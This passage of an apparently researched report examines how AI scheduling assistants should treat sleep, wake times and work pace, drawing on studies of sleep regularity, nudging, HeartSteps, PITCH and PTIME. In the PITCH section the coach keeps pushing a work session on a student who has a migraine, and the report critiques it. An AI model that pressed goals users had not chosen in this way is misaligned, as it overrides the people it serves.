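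These studies are also observational, so the researchers recorded how people slept and didn't change it. Such studies can show that irregular sleepers die sooner on average, but not that the same people would live longer with a fixed alarm. In Windred and colleagues' data, 9.5% of the least regular group smoked and 10.4% did shift work, about twice the shares in the most regular group. The researchers adjusted for both, but other differences probably remain. An undiagnosed illness could also disturb someone's sleep for years before it kills them.

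*Sleep Regularity and Mortality* (Cribb, Sha and colleagues, 2023) analysed 88,975 people. Huang's *Another benefit of regular sleep* (2023) reports that this study also found higher mortality among irregular sleepers. But the study used the same British database, so it is more a check on the analysis than an independent confirmation.

Phillips and Steven (2026), in *Perspective*, say that researchers still don't know how far irregular sleep causes poor health or how much irregularity is harmless. Phillips also worked on Windred and colleagues' study, so this caution comes from someone who thinks regularity is important. A trial that assigned people to regular hours would take many years to measure the effect on deaths, but measuring blood pressure over a few months seems feasible.

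### Can late sleepers move their day earlier?

In *Resetting the late timing of 'night owls' has a positive impact*, Facer-Childs, Middleton and colleagues (2019) ran a small experiment with 22 healthy late sleepers, whose average age was 21. They randomly assigned twelve to a new routine for three weeks and told the other ten only to eat lunch at the same time every day.

The routine involved more than an earlier alarm. Participants had to get up and go to bed two to three hours earlier than usual, keep nearly the same hours on free days, and get plenty of light in the morning and little in the evening. They also had to eat breakfast soon after waking, finish dinner by 19:00, and avoid caffeine after 15:00 and naps after 16:00. Those who exercised did so in the morning.

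| Average | New routine, before | New routine, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell asleep | 2:46 | 1:03 | 1:37 | 2:47 |
| Woke up | 10:31 | 8:36 | 9:37 | 10:51 |
| Hours of sleep | 7.75 | 7.55 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Depression, anxiety and stress score | 19.8 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 13.6 |

The shift of nearly two hours is impressive, and participants lost little or no sleep. Their evening rise in melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night, also came about two hours earlier, which suggests that their body clocks had shifted. They were less sleepy at 8:00 and reacted faster.

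The evidence on mood is weaker. Depression and stress fell significantly in the treated group, but the improvement was not statistically significantly greater than in the other group. The treated group also started with worse scores, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Participants rated their own mood and knew what they had been asked to do. The researchers tested them straight after the three weeks, so it is unclear how long the benefits lasted.

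An assistant that only moved the alarm would copy just one part of this routine. Even after the change, these students woke at 8:36 on average, which is still too late for a 7:30 task.

### What happens when people are paid to sleep?

Some people need longer sleep more than an earlier start. Giuntella, Saccardo and Sadoff (2025), in *Sleep*, ran a field experiment with 1,149 University of Pittsburgh students who wore Fitbits. The main treatment gave students a bedtime reminder each weeknight, feedback in the morning and $4.75 whenever they had slept at least seven hours by 9:00.

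Over four weeks, these students slept an estimated 19 minutes more per weeknight than the control group. After the payments stopped, they still slept about 8 minutes more. Their grades that semester rose by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, although this result was barely statistically significant.

The extra sleep seems to have replaced screen time around bedtime, and total study time didn't change, so an assistant that protects sleep may not reduce what its user gets done. Reminders and feedback without payments had a smaller effect during the four weeks, so an assistant that only reminds its user about bedtime would probably add less than 19 minutes of sleep.

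The results may not apply everywhere. Giuntella and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with very sleep-deprived workers in India increased their sleep at night but not their productivity.

*Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, by Avery, Giuntella and Jiao, reports a related experiment in which some students wanted ways to commit themselves to sleeping more. These students resemble someone who sets an alarm on Sunday for an early run and ignores it on Tuesday, except that their temptation is to stay up. An assistant could let such users choose a bedtime in advance, then stop suggesting tasks after that time.

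### Snoozing and smart alarms

*You don't lose if you snooze*, from Stockholm University, describes two studies by Tina Sundelin and colleagues (2023) that suggest an assistant would be wrong to treat snoozing as a failure to get up. *Snoozing your alarm may boost brain functioning*, from BBC Science Focus, reports that 69% of 1,732 people surveyed used the snooze button. Snoozers slept 13 minutes less on work nights and were more often evening types, according to Sundelin's account in The Conversation, *Hitting snooze on your alarm might not actually make you more tired*.

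In the second study, 31 regular snoozers slept in a laboratory. On one morning their alarm rang 30 minutes before they had to get up, and they could snooze three times. On another it rang only when they had to get up. When they snoozed, they lost about six minutes of sleep but did slightly better on several mental tests immediately after getting up. Their mood and sleepiness did not differ between the two mornings.

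Both mornings ended at the same time, so the study doesn't show what happens when snoozing makes someone late. It also included only people who snooze regularly and fall back to sleep easily. For them, an assistant can leave the habit alone and schedule the first task from when they actually get up. If someone snoozes because they never get enough sleep, removing an early task would probably help more than a louder alarm.

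Other alarms adjust to the user's sleep. Sleep Cycle's *Meet the Smart Alarm* describes an app that tracks sleep and rings during the user's lightest sleep within a chosen window. Garmin's Smart Wake does something similar on a watch. A headband from the company Muse, unrelated to Meta's agent, measures brain activity and, as Gadgets & Wearables reports, still rings at the latest set time if light sleep never comes. Apple's and Google's phones have long let users choose regular bedtimes and wake times. None of these products appears to move the alarm by itself to make room for a new appointment.

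Smart alarms are meant to wake people from light sleep. The idea is plausible, because people who wake from deep sleep tend to be groggier, but light sleep is hard to detect. *Sleep apps*, a 2021 review, cites research in which only 3 of 73 apps had been compared with laboratory sleep recordings, and all three matched them poorly. Newer devices may do better, especially those that measure brain activity.

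Detecting light sleep more accurately may still not make people feel better. *The Efficacy of a Multimodal Bedroom-Based ‘Smart’ Alarm System* (Campanella, Byun and colleagues, 2024) tested an alarm that brightened the room once a sensor detected light sleep, and also added warmth and gentle sound. Compared with an ordinary alarm, it made no overall difference to reaction times, sleepiness or mood. The researchers found some benefits and some harms in smaller groups, but judging by their statistics, one of those groups had only six people. Android Authority's *I tested Garmin's newest Smart Wake feature* (2025) also found the feature no better than a regular alarm, though that was one reviewer's experience.

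A smart alarm can also reduce sleep. If it has a 30-minute window and rings halfway through on average, the person loses 15 minutes of sleep a day, or 75 minutes over five work days. That is most of the 95 minutes of sleep a week that the payments in Giuntella and colleagues' study added. People who enjoy a gentler alarm may still think it worthwhile, but the evidence doesn't justify turning one on for everyone.

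### Keep the usual hour or suggest another?

The main reason to keep a person's usual waking hour is that an earlier alarm reliably ends sleep sooner, but going to bed earlier takes effort, so the person may lose sleep. Their usual hour may also suit their body clock, and they may like their late evenings. Evening types have more mental health problems on average, but Chauhan, Faßbender and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep Matters in Chronotype and Mental Health Association*, note recent evidence that poor sleep quality may explain part of the difference. If so, waking these people earlier could make their mental health worse.

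On the other side, *Perils of the Nighttime*, by Lok, Weed and colleagues, linked late sleep to more physical and mental disorders among 73,888 British adults, whatever their chronotype. This evidence is also observational, and illness can keep people up late. Facer-Childs and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a change is possible, at least for young people willing to follow a demanding routine.

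By default, an assistant should keep the user's usual wake time and ask before adding anything that requires an earlier alarm. It should explain what the change would require, for example, "This means getting up at 6:00. Do you want to move your bedtime too?" If a user wants an earlier day, the assistant could offer a three-week trial that also adjusts bedtime, light exposure and mealtimes, then ask how they feel. Whether it should urge an earlier day on someone who hasn't asked for one is a separate ethical question.

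If a user wakes much later on weekends than on weekdays, the assistant should first see whether the weekday can start later. Waking them at 7:00 on Saturday would make their hours more regular, but it could also take away sleep they need after a week of short nights. Phillips and Steven list the choice between catching up on sleep and keeping regular hours as an open question. Moving the first weekday meeting later avoids the choice, and an assistant that manages the calendar can suggest it.

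### Shift workers and parents

Many people can't choose when they wake. A nurse on rotating shifts or the parent of a baby may have very irregular sleep that no alarm can fix. Naps and broken nights also lower the regularity score, so a parent could score worse for sensibly napping after a bad night. Windred and colleagues' participants were mostly in their fifties, sixties and seventies, so the study provides little evidence about new parents. An assistant that shows these users a falling score each morning would mostly add to their worries.

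An assistant could be more useful by working around the hours a person can't change. After a night shift, it can keep the morning free of calls and deliveries. After a night of broken sleep, it can offer to postpone optional tasks and leave time for a nap.

Employers have more control than an assistant does over when shift workers wake. In Ikeda and colleagues' study, workers' morning blood pressure was about 2.8 points higher for each extra hour of spread in their start times. That doesn't prove that irregular starts raised it, but it is a reason for an employer's scheduling software to keep start times steady where it can, and to publish the rota early enough for people to plan their sleep.

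## When may an assistant push a person towards a different pace?

An assistant can change someone's pace without overruling them. Google Calendar has an optional setting called "speedy meetings", which makes a new half-hour meeting 25 minutes long and a new one-hour meeting 50 minutes long. Anyone who wants the full hour can still move the end time. If an employer turned the setting on for everyone, it would become a default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. It would also be a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that steers behaviour without removing any options or greatly changing the money or effort they require.

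In the example day, this would end both meetings ten minutes earlier, at 10:50 and 14:50, and give the user 20 more minutes of slack, unless colleagues kept talking until the hour.

An assistant could also nudge its user by reminding them to eat lunch, showing how many evenings they worked last month, or listing tomorrow's free slot above tonight's. Refusing to book anything after 18:00 isn't a nudge, because it removes an option. Nudges can speed people up too. Telling someone "You have three free slots this afternoon" is a small push towards a fuller day.

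An assistant needs a better justification for a push that works well than for one that does nothing, since an ineffective push is only a nuisance.

### How well do nudges work?

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens et al. (2022) pooled 447 effects from studies of eating, saving, energy use and other behaviour. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, a nudge of that size would move an average person to about the 67th percentile of people who weren't nudged.

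However, researchers are more likely to publish a study if the nudge worked. Mertens and colleagues found moderate signs of this bias in their own data, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues considered it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). When they re-estimated the average effect with a method that allows for unpublished studies, it fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

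The results differed by type of nudge. The calendar examples below are only illustrations and were not part of the analysis.

| Type of nudge | Calendar example | Average before correction | Average after correction | Evidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Showing last month's working evenings | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence against an average effect |
| Structure | Making new meetings 50 minutes long | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
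| Assistance | Sending a reminder to stop for lunch | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence against an average effect |

Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero, as Maier and colleagues point out. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) estimates that, in their model, the true effects of different nudges vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Nudges that work as intended would then have an average effect of 0.26, but about 45% of all nudges would have the opposite effect.

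The same data fit a more optimistic account in which few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a minority work well. Either way, a company has to test its own nudge rather than assume it works.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, largely avoided the problem of missing studies by collecting the trials of two American government teams that specialise in nudges, whether or not the trials had been published. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges increased the share of people who did what the team wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

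*Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues that the academic average includes invalid tests and combines results that aren't comparable. The government average also mixes very different nudges, but it includes the ones that failed. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that 17.2% of people took the desired action without a nudge. If the same share of users stopped for lunch on busy days, a reminder as effective as the government average would raise that share to 18.6%.

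Defaults may be much more powerful. DellaVigna and Linos excluded them from the main comparison and noted that they tend to have larger effects. Automatic enrolment in the retirement plans that Beshears and colleagues reviewed changed participation far more than a typical reminder could. Replication Index describes a cafeteria study in which customers ate more on days with larger portions. A one-hour meeting slot may work similarly, with people talking until the hour is up. Anyone testing shorter meetings would have to check whether people booked a second meeting to finish the first.

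Some nudges make people act sooner without making more people act. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analysed 123 trials and two large experiments on COVID-19 vaccination. In one experiment, reminders increased vaccinations at the health provider that sent them by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. The increase in vaccinations anywhere in California was 1.0 points. After eight weeks, that statewide increase was only 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance.

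Counting breaks taken within ten minutes of a reminder could mislead a company in the same way, since some users would have stopped soon anyway.

Saccardo and colleagues also found that nudges had less effect on people who already had little interest in the behaviour. They find this somewhat reassuring, because a nudge that mainly helps people do what they already intended is unlikely to force an unwanted choice on them. But their 123 trials largely left out defaults too, so the reassurance applies better to reminders than to an assistant that fills in the calendar by default.

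### HeartSteps and the fading effect of prompts

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to move more, sends prompts much like those a scheduling assistant might send. In its first trial, which 37 people completed, the app could contact each participant at five times a day for six weeks. Each time, it randomly chose whether to send a suggestion, with a 60% chance of doing so (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018, *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials*). It sent nothing if the person was driving or already walking.

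Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial because it randomises moments instead of people. Each participant had 210 such moments, so the researchers could compare the same person's steps with and without a prompt and get useful results from a small group.

Half the suggestions were for a walk of two to five minutes. At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps over the next half hour, roughly doubling the usual number. Over the six weeks, it added an average of only 59 steps, less than a minute of walking. By day 29, Seewald and colleagues could no longer detect an effect. The other suggestions, such as standing up or stretching, had no detectable effect on steps, but step counts would not show whether people stretched.

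The timing of prompts also mattered. Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, found that people began to respond about ten minutes after a prompt and the effect tapered off at around 40 minutes. People generally responded more on weekdays and when they had recently been sitting still. An assistant's suggestion to take a walk will therefore probably have very little effect if it comes ten minutes before a call.

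Early prompts may have had a longer-lasting benefit. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) estimates that a prompt at the start of the trial raised daily steps in week six by 344. That would be a remarkable result for a single notification, but the estimate comes from only 37 people and needs testing in a larger trial before anyone relies on it.

*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* describes another six-week trial, with students, in which the benefit of text messages shrank over time, as the effects did in HeartSteps. More frequent prompts may make things worse. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that they can burden people and lead them to ignore prompts and disengage.

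A user's silence is also hard to interpret. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a missing response can be a sign of disengagement, not just a neutral outcome. An eleventh reminder about lunch is unlikely to help someone who has ignored ten, whether they have decided to skip lunch or stopped reading the reminders.

### PITCH and the changing daily goal

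Besides sending reminders, a language model can respond to an objection, suggest a compromise and ask again. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to this by giving 12 graduate students a coach called PITCH for 14 days in October 2024. PITCH ran on GPT-4 inside the workplace chat app Slack. Each morning it asked about the day's plans, and each evening it asked how they had gone, which produced 336 conversations.

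Each student used two versions, each for a week, in random order. The fixed version always had the same general aim of helping the student plan or reflect. The rotating version also had a specific goal that changed daily, such as mindfulness, exercise or a block of undisturbed work. The earlier design paper, *PITCH* (2024), says the researchers hoped this variety would keep people engaged.

Abbas and colleagues then labelled what the students were doing in each message, and a message could have more than one label. The table gives each label's average share of the students' turns in a conversation.

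| What the student did | Changing goal | Fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggestion | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| Refused or disagreed | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Described plans | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| Explained their situation | 10.2% | 14.3% |

The changing goal led to more compliance and more refusal. Students accepted about 5.5 times as often as they refused with the fixed goal, and 2.8 times as often with the changing goal. Abbas and colleagues think the changing version made more varied suggestions, some of which suited the students badly. The higher compliance doesn't show that PITCH had become more persuasive, since the students may have had more suggestions to accept. It is also easier to tell a chatbot you will take a break than to take one.

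The results of a push varied across the conversations. One student said that back-to-back meetings left no time for a five-minute mindfulness break, so PITCH suggested a few deep breaths between meetings instead. The student agreed, and that evening reported feeling calmer and more in control.

In another exchange, about scheduling breaks, the same student objected, "please don't generalize productivity for me". The student didn't like to interrupt a good run of work. A profile that recorded the student as "likes breaks" or "dislikes breaks" would have been wrong part of the time.

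A student with a migraine had a worse experience. PITCH was meant to schedule a session of undisturbed work that day. When the student mentioned the migraine, PITCH expressed sympathy, then tried three more times to schedule the session, until the student said no thanks. On another evening, when a student complained of being "tortured" by coursework, PITCH asked whether tasks 5, 6 and 7 were finished.

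PITCH also changed how some students treated their time off. Five of the 12 sent it unprompted updates, including one who reported finishing three tasks and "having lunch now". PITCH approved of the lunch break, then asked whether the student was ready to start the next task afterwards. Abbas and colleagues suggest that students felt accountable to the coach. This may help someone who wants to finish a thesis, but it could also make them feel they have to explain a lunch break.

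The students ignored PITCH fairly often, and 109 of the 336 conversations ended with a message they didn't answer. This may not show resistance, because PITCH replied to every message, even "bye", so students could only end a conversation by not answering.

The study was small, and its participants, nearly all computer science students, had volunteered to try a productivity agent. GPT-4 is also far behind the models in today's assistants, which would probably handle the migraine better. But someone had given PITCH a goal that the student hadn't chosen, and a better model wouldn't fix that. A more capable model might pursue that goal more tactfully and be harder to refuse.

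Abbas and colleagues suggest that an assistant should notice resistance and change the subject. They also argue that it shouldn't adapt completely, because someone who dislikes breaks might still benefit from them. This raises the question of whose view should prevail when the assistant's designers think a user would be better off at a different pace.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging, wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". By this test, an assistant may not push a user to work more or less just because its designers value hard work or leisure.

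In a 2018 article on the test, Sunstein described cases where it works well. Some people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it, such as a user who wants to eat at noon but loses track of time. Others know they have trouble with self-control. A user who wants to stop at 18:00 but always starts one more task may welcome a reminder at 17:45.

The test has a problem when the nudge changes the user's judgement. Suppose one assistant fills its user's afternoons, and after six months the user says that busy days suit them. If another assistant had kept the afternoons open, the same user would have said after six months that quiet days suit them. Both assistants pass if we ask the user at the end, so we can't use the test to choose between them. A company could also pass it by getting people used to whatever it sells.

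Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't give a single answer here. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed people actively choose. For a schedule, that could mean looking at sleep, stress and time with family as well as satisfaction, and asking new users what they want before the assistant has shaped their days.

Someone who reluctantly tries a slower week may come to enjoy it, just as people come to like music they once found dull, so a changed preference isn't always a bad sign. Asking the user which pace they prefer before the change, after it, and again after a return to the old schedule would help. A preference for the slower week is more convincing if the user can compare the two schedules than if they have forgotten what the old one was like.

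### Stated, revealed or reflective preferences?

The dispute is partly about which of a person's preferences should count as their own judgement. The argument for following stated preferences is that the user can check whether the assistant has done so. If someone asks for two free evenings a week and gets one, the assistant has failed, whatever it inferred about the user's deeper wishes. But people give instructions without knowing how the week will turn out, and someone who asks on Sunday for a demanding schedule may have a migraine on Tuesday.

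Revealed preferences reflect how the week went, but the assistant may have produced the choices it learns from. If it books seven tasks and the user leaves them there, it could conclude that the user likes full days and book seven again tomorrow. As with the retirement plans, leaving a default in place shows very little about what someone wants. Even a removed task may only mean that the user was tired.

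Reflective preferences seem closest to what Sunstein's test is meant to capture. But whoever works out those preferences can easily mistake their own opinion for the user's considered view. An assistant could keep pushing and dismiss every refusal by claiming that the user would agree if they thought about it properly.

A reasonable compromise is to let a guess about reflective preferences justify a question but not an action. An assistant that sees five late nights in a row could say, "You've worked past 20:00 every day this week. Would you like me to keep tomorrow evening free?" The facts help the user reflect, and the answer gives the assistant a stated preference to follow. If the user says no, the assistant should accept this rather than treat it as a misunderstanding to correct.

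### Nudges that keep changing

The legal scholar Karen Yeung raised a different worry in a 2017 article on what Yeung called "hypernudges". A traditional nudge, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, is the same for everyone and stays unchanged long enough for people to examine it. Software that draws on a stream of personal data can give each person a different nudge and keep adjusting it as they respond. Yeung argued that this makes hypernudges unusually powerful and that privacy notices about data collection aren't an adequate safeguard.

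Later versions of HeartSteps have the features that concern Yeung. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes an algorithm that sets the chance of sending a prompt based on the time of day, the weather, recent activity and what it has learned about when people are receptive. This seems fairly harmless in an app that people use because they want to walk more. But if a scheduler used the same method to get users to accept more tasks, it might learn to prompt them at 17:30, when they are too tired to object.

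The evidence that prompts lose their effect over time makes this less alarming, because many users will stop paying attention to them. It doesn't remove the worry, since an adaptive system is partly meant to find the moments when prompts still work. Defaults are more worrying because they don't need the user's attention. An assistant that shortens the gaps between meetings by a minute a week could change someone's pace without sending them a message.

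A standard reply to critics of nudging is that some default is unavoidable. An assistant has to give a new meeting some initial length and schedule the first task of the day for some time. If the default meeting is an hour, keeping it influences people just as much as changing it to 50 minutes. Thaler and Sunstein made this argument about cafeterias, which have to put some food at the front of the line.

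The reply is correct about defaults, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A calendar needs some starting length for meetings, but an assistant doesn't have to send a fourth message about undisturbed work, and a company doesn't have to adjust the default for each user every night. An assistant can also sometimes ask people to choose for themselves. Asking about every setting would be exhausting, but one question about how full the user wants a normal day to be would take a few seconds.

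When a default is necessary, designers still have to justify the one they pick. Fifty-minute meetings are fairly easy to defend because they give people time to get to the next room, and anyone can still book the full hour. A default that fills every free hour is harder to defend because it suits only people who like very full days, and everyone else has to keep undoing it.

### When people want to be held to a pace

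Some people want a limit that is stronger than a nudge and will still hold when they are tempted to ignore it. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, studied 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class chose their own and lost marks for each day a paper was late.

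Anyone who cared only about flexibility should have chosen the last day of term for all three papers, since they could still submit early. Only about a quarter did. The rest gave themselves earlier deadlines, with a penalty for missing them and no direct reward for meeting them. The most likely explanation is that they expected to procrastinate and wanted protection from it.

The class with evenly spaced deadlines still got better marks on average. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned students to the two classes, but a second experiment with random assignment had a similar result. In it, 60 people proofread three texts over three weeks. Those with weekly deadlines found the most errors, those who chose their own came next, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. Choosing their own deadlines seemed to help people, but they didn't choose the most effective ones.

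These results need independent support, partly because a journal later retracted a different paper Ariely co-wrote, about honesty, over fabricated data. Ariely denies fabricating it. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) again found that many students wanted to set their own deadlines, but did not find that deadlines made students more likely to finish. The desire for commitment therefore looks better established than its benefits.

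The same tool can also slow a person's pace. A user might tell the assistant on Sunday to schedule no work after 18:00 that week. At 17:50 on Tuesday, with a report half finished, they ask for another hour. As with the early run, both requests are genuine. On Tuesday the user knows more about the report, but on Sunday they could consider the whole week without being in the middle of a task.

It would help if the user also decided on Sunday how firmly the assistant should hold them to the limit. On a mild setting, the assistant would remind them of their earlier request and then do whatever they now ask. On a firmer one, it would let them work late that night but make them wait until the next day to change the limit for the rest of the week. Even the firmest setting should let them override the limit in an emergency. In Ariely and Wertenbroch's course, too, students could hand in a paper late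 if they accepted the penalty.

The commitment should also have an end date, since its benefits are uncertain. After two weeks, the assistant could ask whether stopping at 18:00 has made the evenings better or only made the user anxious about unfinished work.

### How far may it go without being asked?

If the user has asked for a push, the assistant can be fairly persistent within the limits they agreed on. Without such a request, it should usually raise the idea once, give its reason and drop the subject if the user declines. It could try again after a real change in the user's life, such as a new job or several weeks of very short sleep, but not just because the designers have set a new daily goal. The same rules should apply whether the assistant is suggesting a busier schedule or a slower one.

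An assistant should be most restrained when someone else gains from the push. An employer may want more meetings accepted, and a company that earns a commission on bookings may want its users to go out on Friday. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nobody should use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. An assistant could apply this by giving the true reason for each suggestion, including any commission. If it says only "You're free on Friday," it leaves out the commission, which the user would probably want to know about.

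Nudges are harder to defend publicly when every user gets a different one, because no outsider sees them all. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends that researchers report the probability of sending each prompt and the limits on burden as part of the system. Scheduling companies could do the same and also give each user a list of the prompts they received, the defaults that changed and the reason for each. Someone whose gaps had shrunk by a minute a week could then see the change and reverse it.

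## How can an assistant find out what pace a person wants?

An assistant can learn a user's preferred pace by asking, by watching which proposals the user accepts and rejects, or by reading past calendars. Reading past calendars is the most likely of the three to give a wrong answer, though it takes no effort from the user.

### What a past calendar records

In *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007) interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers about how they arranged meetings and free time. The reasons people gave for accepting a meeting fell into seven groups. These reasons included how important, urgent and interesting the meeting was, who was hosting and attending it, how it would affect other meetings, and how often it had already moved. Only one of the seven groups covered preferences, both their own and other people's.

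A calendar mixes what people like with what they felt they had to accept. Suppose a user receives 40 invitations in a year to meetings after 17:00, 30 from their manager and 10 from colleagues. They accept 27 of the manager's invitations and 2 of the colleagues', which they feel free to refuse. They accept only 20% of the invitations they feel free to refuse, but a program that uses their overall rate of 73% could easily infer that they don't mind working late.

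Separating invitations by host would help in this example, but managers aren't the only source of pressure. Calendars also leave a lot out. Someone may have spent an empty hour taking a walk or frantically catching up on email. Old calendars can also be misleading if the person's life has changed since then, for example because they had a baby.

Old calendars are still useful for facts, such as how many meetings a user usually has. An assistant can also use them to ask more concrete questions. "How busy do you like to be?" is hard to answer, but most people could say whether they would prefer more days like last Tuesday, with six meetings, or last Thursday, with two.

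### How much does an accepted proposal prove?

A person's responses to proposals are easier to interpret than old calendars because the assistant knows what it offered. In *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences*, Oh and Smith (2005) suggested learning simple preferences, such as time of day, by observing the user, and then learning more complicated trade-offs from the user's choices between pairs of options. The same method could work for pace if the assistant showed two drafts of a whole day.

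Bayes' rule gives a way to update an estimate after each choice. If $s$ is the slack the user prefers and $c$ is what they chose, then

$$P(s \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(c \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Suppose the assistant thinks a user is equally likely to prefer 30, 90 or 150 minutes of slack. It shows the user two draft schedules, one with 60 minutes of slack and one with 120. Suppose the user would pick the 120-minute draft 20% of the time if they prefer 30 minutes, 50% if they prefer 90, and 80% if they prefer 150. If the user picks that draft, this one choice changes the probabilities considerably, from 33% each to 13%, 33% and 53%.

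Now suppose the assistant books a packed day and the user leaves it alone. Many people would do that whatever pace they preferred, so we might put the chances of it at 95%, 85% and 80%. The probabilities then barely change, to 37%, 33% and 31%.

If the program treats 20 days without edits as 20 independent pieces of evidence, it will assign an 88% probability to the user wanting only 30 minutes of slack. But a single habit, such as never editing the calendar, could explain all 20 days, so the program should count them as little more than one observation. It should give far more weight to a task the user deleted or a draft they chose.

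### PTIME, an assistant that learned from choices

Researchers have been trying since at least the 1990s to build calendar assistants that learn. Kozierok's *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* describes an agent at the MIT Media Lab that watched its user, took direct feedback and let the user hand over scheduling gradually as their trust grew.

PTIME (Personalized Time Management) was a more ambitious attempt from the 2000s, part of a large American research project on software assistants that learn, called CALO. When PTIME couldn't fully meet a request, for example because no time suited everyone, it proposed compromises, such as a shorter meeting or a morning instead of an afternoon. It tried to rank these compromises as the user would.

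The 2007 version of the model judged each option on seven criteria:

- the time window
- the duration
- overlaps and ordering
- the location
- the participants
- changes to existing meetings
- other people's preferences

If $z_i$ is how well an option satisfies criterion $i$, the option's score is

$$F = \sum_i a_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} a_{ij} \min(z_i, z_j)$$

The weight $a_i$ measures how much a criterion matters on its own, and $a_{ij}$ measures how two criteria interact. With seven criteria, each user has 7 single weights and 21 pair weights, for a total of 28.

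The pairs let the model represent a person's dislike of lopsided compromises. Suppose time and duration each have a weight of 0.3, and their interaction has a weight of 0.4. A meeting at the perfect time but far too short, with scores of 1 and 0.2, gets 0.44. A meeting that is moderately good on both, with scores of 0.6, gets 0.60. A plain average would give both meetings 0.60.

However, this model had no term for pace. In the interviews, people mentioned how dense and fragmented their calendars were and how many meetings they had in a day, but these were not among the seven criteria. Berry and colleagues explain that they left out some other properties of the whole schedule, such as its stability, because their solver couldn't handle them easily. Density was probably hard for the solver too. A user could tell PTIME that duration mattered more than location, but couldn't use any setting of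 the 28 numbers to tell it that four meetings a day were enough.

To get starting values, PTIME asked users to sort the criteria by importance on a few screens, any of which they could skip. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, recalls that PTIME then typically showed ten possible schedules, mixing the ones it rated highest with some quite different ones, and updated its model by comparing the schedule the user picked with the others.

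The final score combined what users had stated with what PTIME had learned:

$$F' = \alpha F_{\text{stated}} + (1-\alpha) F_{\text{learned}}$$

The designers planned to lower $\alpha$ over time. If a user's answers gave duration a weight of 0.30 and their choices suggested 0.10, the combined weight would be 0.26 when $\alpha$ was 0.8 and 0.14 when it had fallen to 0.2. Lowering $\alpha$ makes sense for meeting lengths, where people may not know their own habits. It would be risky for pace, because a request for two free evenings a week would gradually count for less if the user had been too busy to keep them free.

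Users were satisfied with PTIME, and one of the first three schedules it listed was usually acceptable. But the preferences people stated matched their "true" preferences only weakly, and the trials with users did not show that a model based on their answers did better than one with random weights. Berry and colleagues suspected that people may have picked the first acceptable option without looking for the best one, in which case PTIME was partly learning from the order in which it listed the options.

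Users also wanted to understand why an assistant made its suggestions, and earlier research had found them reluctant to spend much time describing their preferences. Weber and Yorke-Smith concluded in *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant* that developers shouldn't neglect simple problems just because they don't need clever AI. Limiting the number of meetings per day is a good example of such a problem.

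### A year of clashing events

Modern language models can read far more context than PTIME could, but they may still not learn a person's priorities well. In January, *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using CalConflictBench, a set of invented calendars in which events keep clashing.

The researchers interviewed people in jobs such as laboratory head, doctoral student and engineer, and studied real calendars. They used the results to write hidden priorities for each role, such as putting deadlines first, and generated a year of meetings and scheduling conflicts. Human reviewers checked whether the "correct" choices fitted those priorities. The test covered ten synthetic users with 104 decisions each.

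Each trial in the main test had five clashing events. The model received an organisation chart and up to 20 earlier clashes with the user's decisions, then accepted one event and ranked all five. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-Think were each wrong on 35% of decisions over the year, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 38%. GPT-5's mistakes were often near misses, and on average it ranked the right event about two-thirds of a place below the top.

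Perhaps more worrying, most models barely improved as they saw more of the user's decisions. GPT-5 made only 9% fewer errors in the last quarter of the year than in the first. Showing Qwen3-8B more history didn't reliably help either.

In one case, the user had a doctor's appointment at the same time as a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 kept the appointment. Qwen3-32B chose the meeting. Its stated reason was that the user could generally reschedule a medical visit. An assistant that regularly decided this way would gradually make a person's week more work-centred, even if each decision sounded reasonable.

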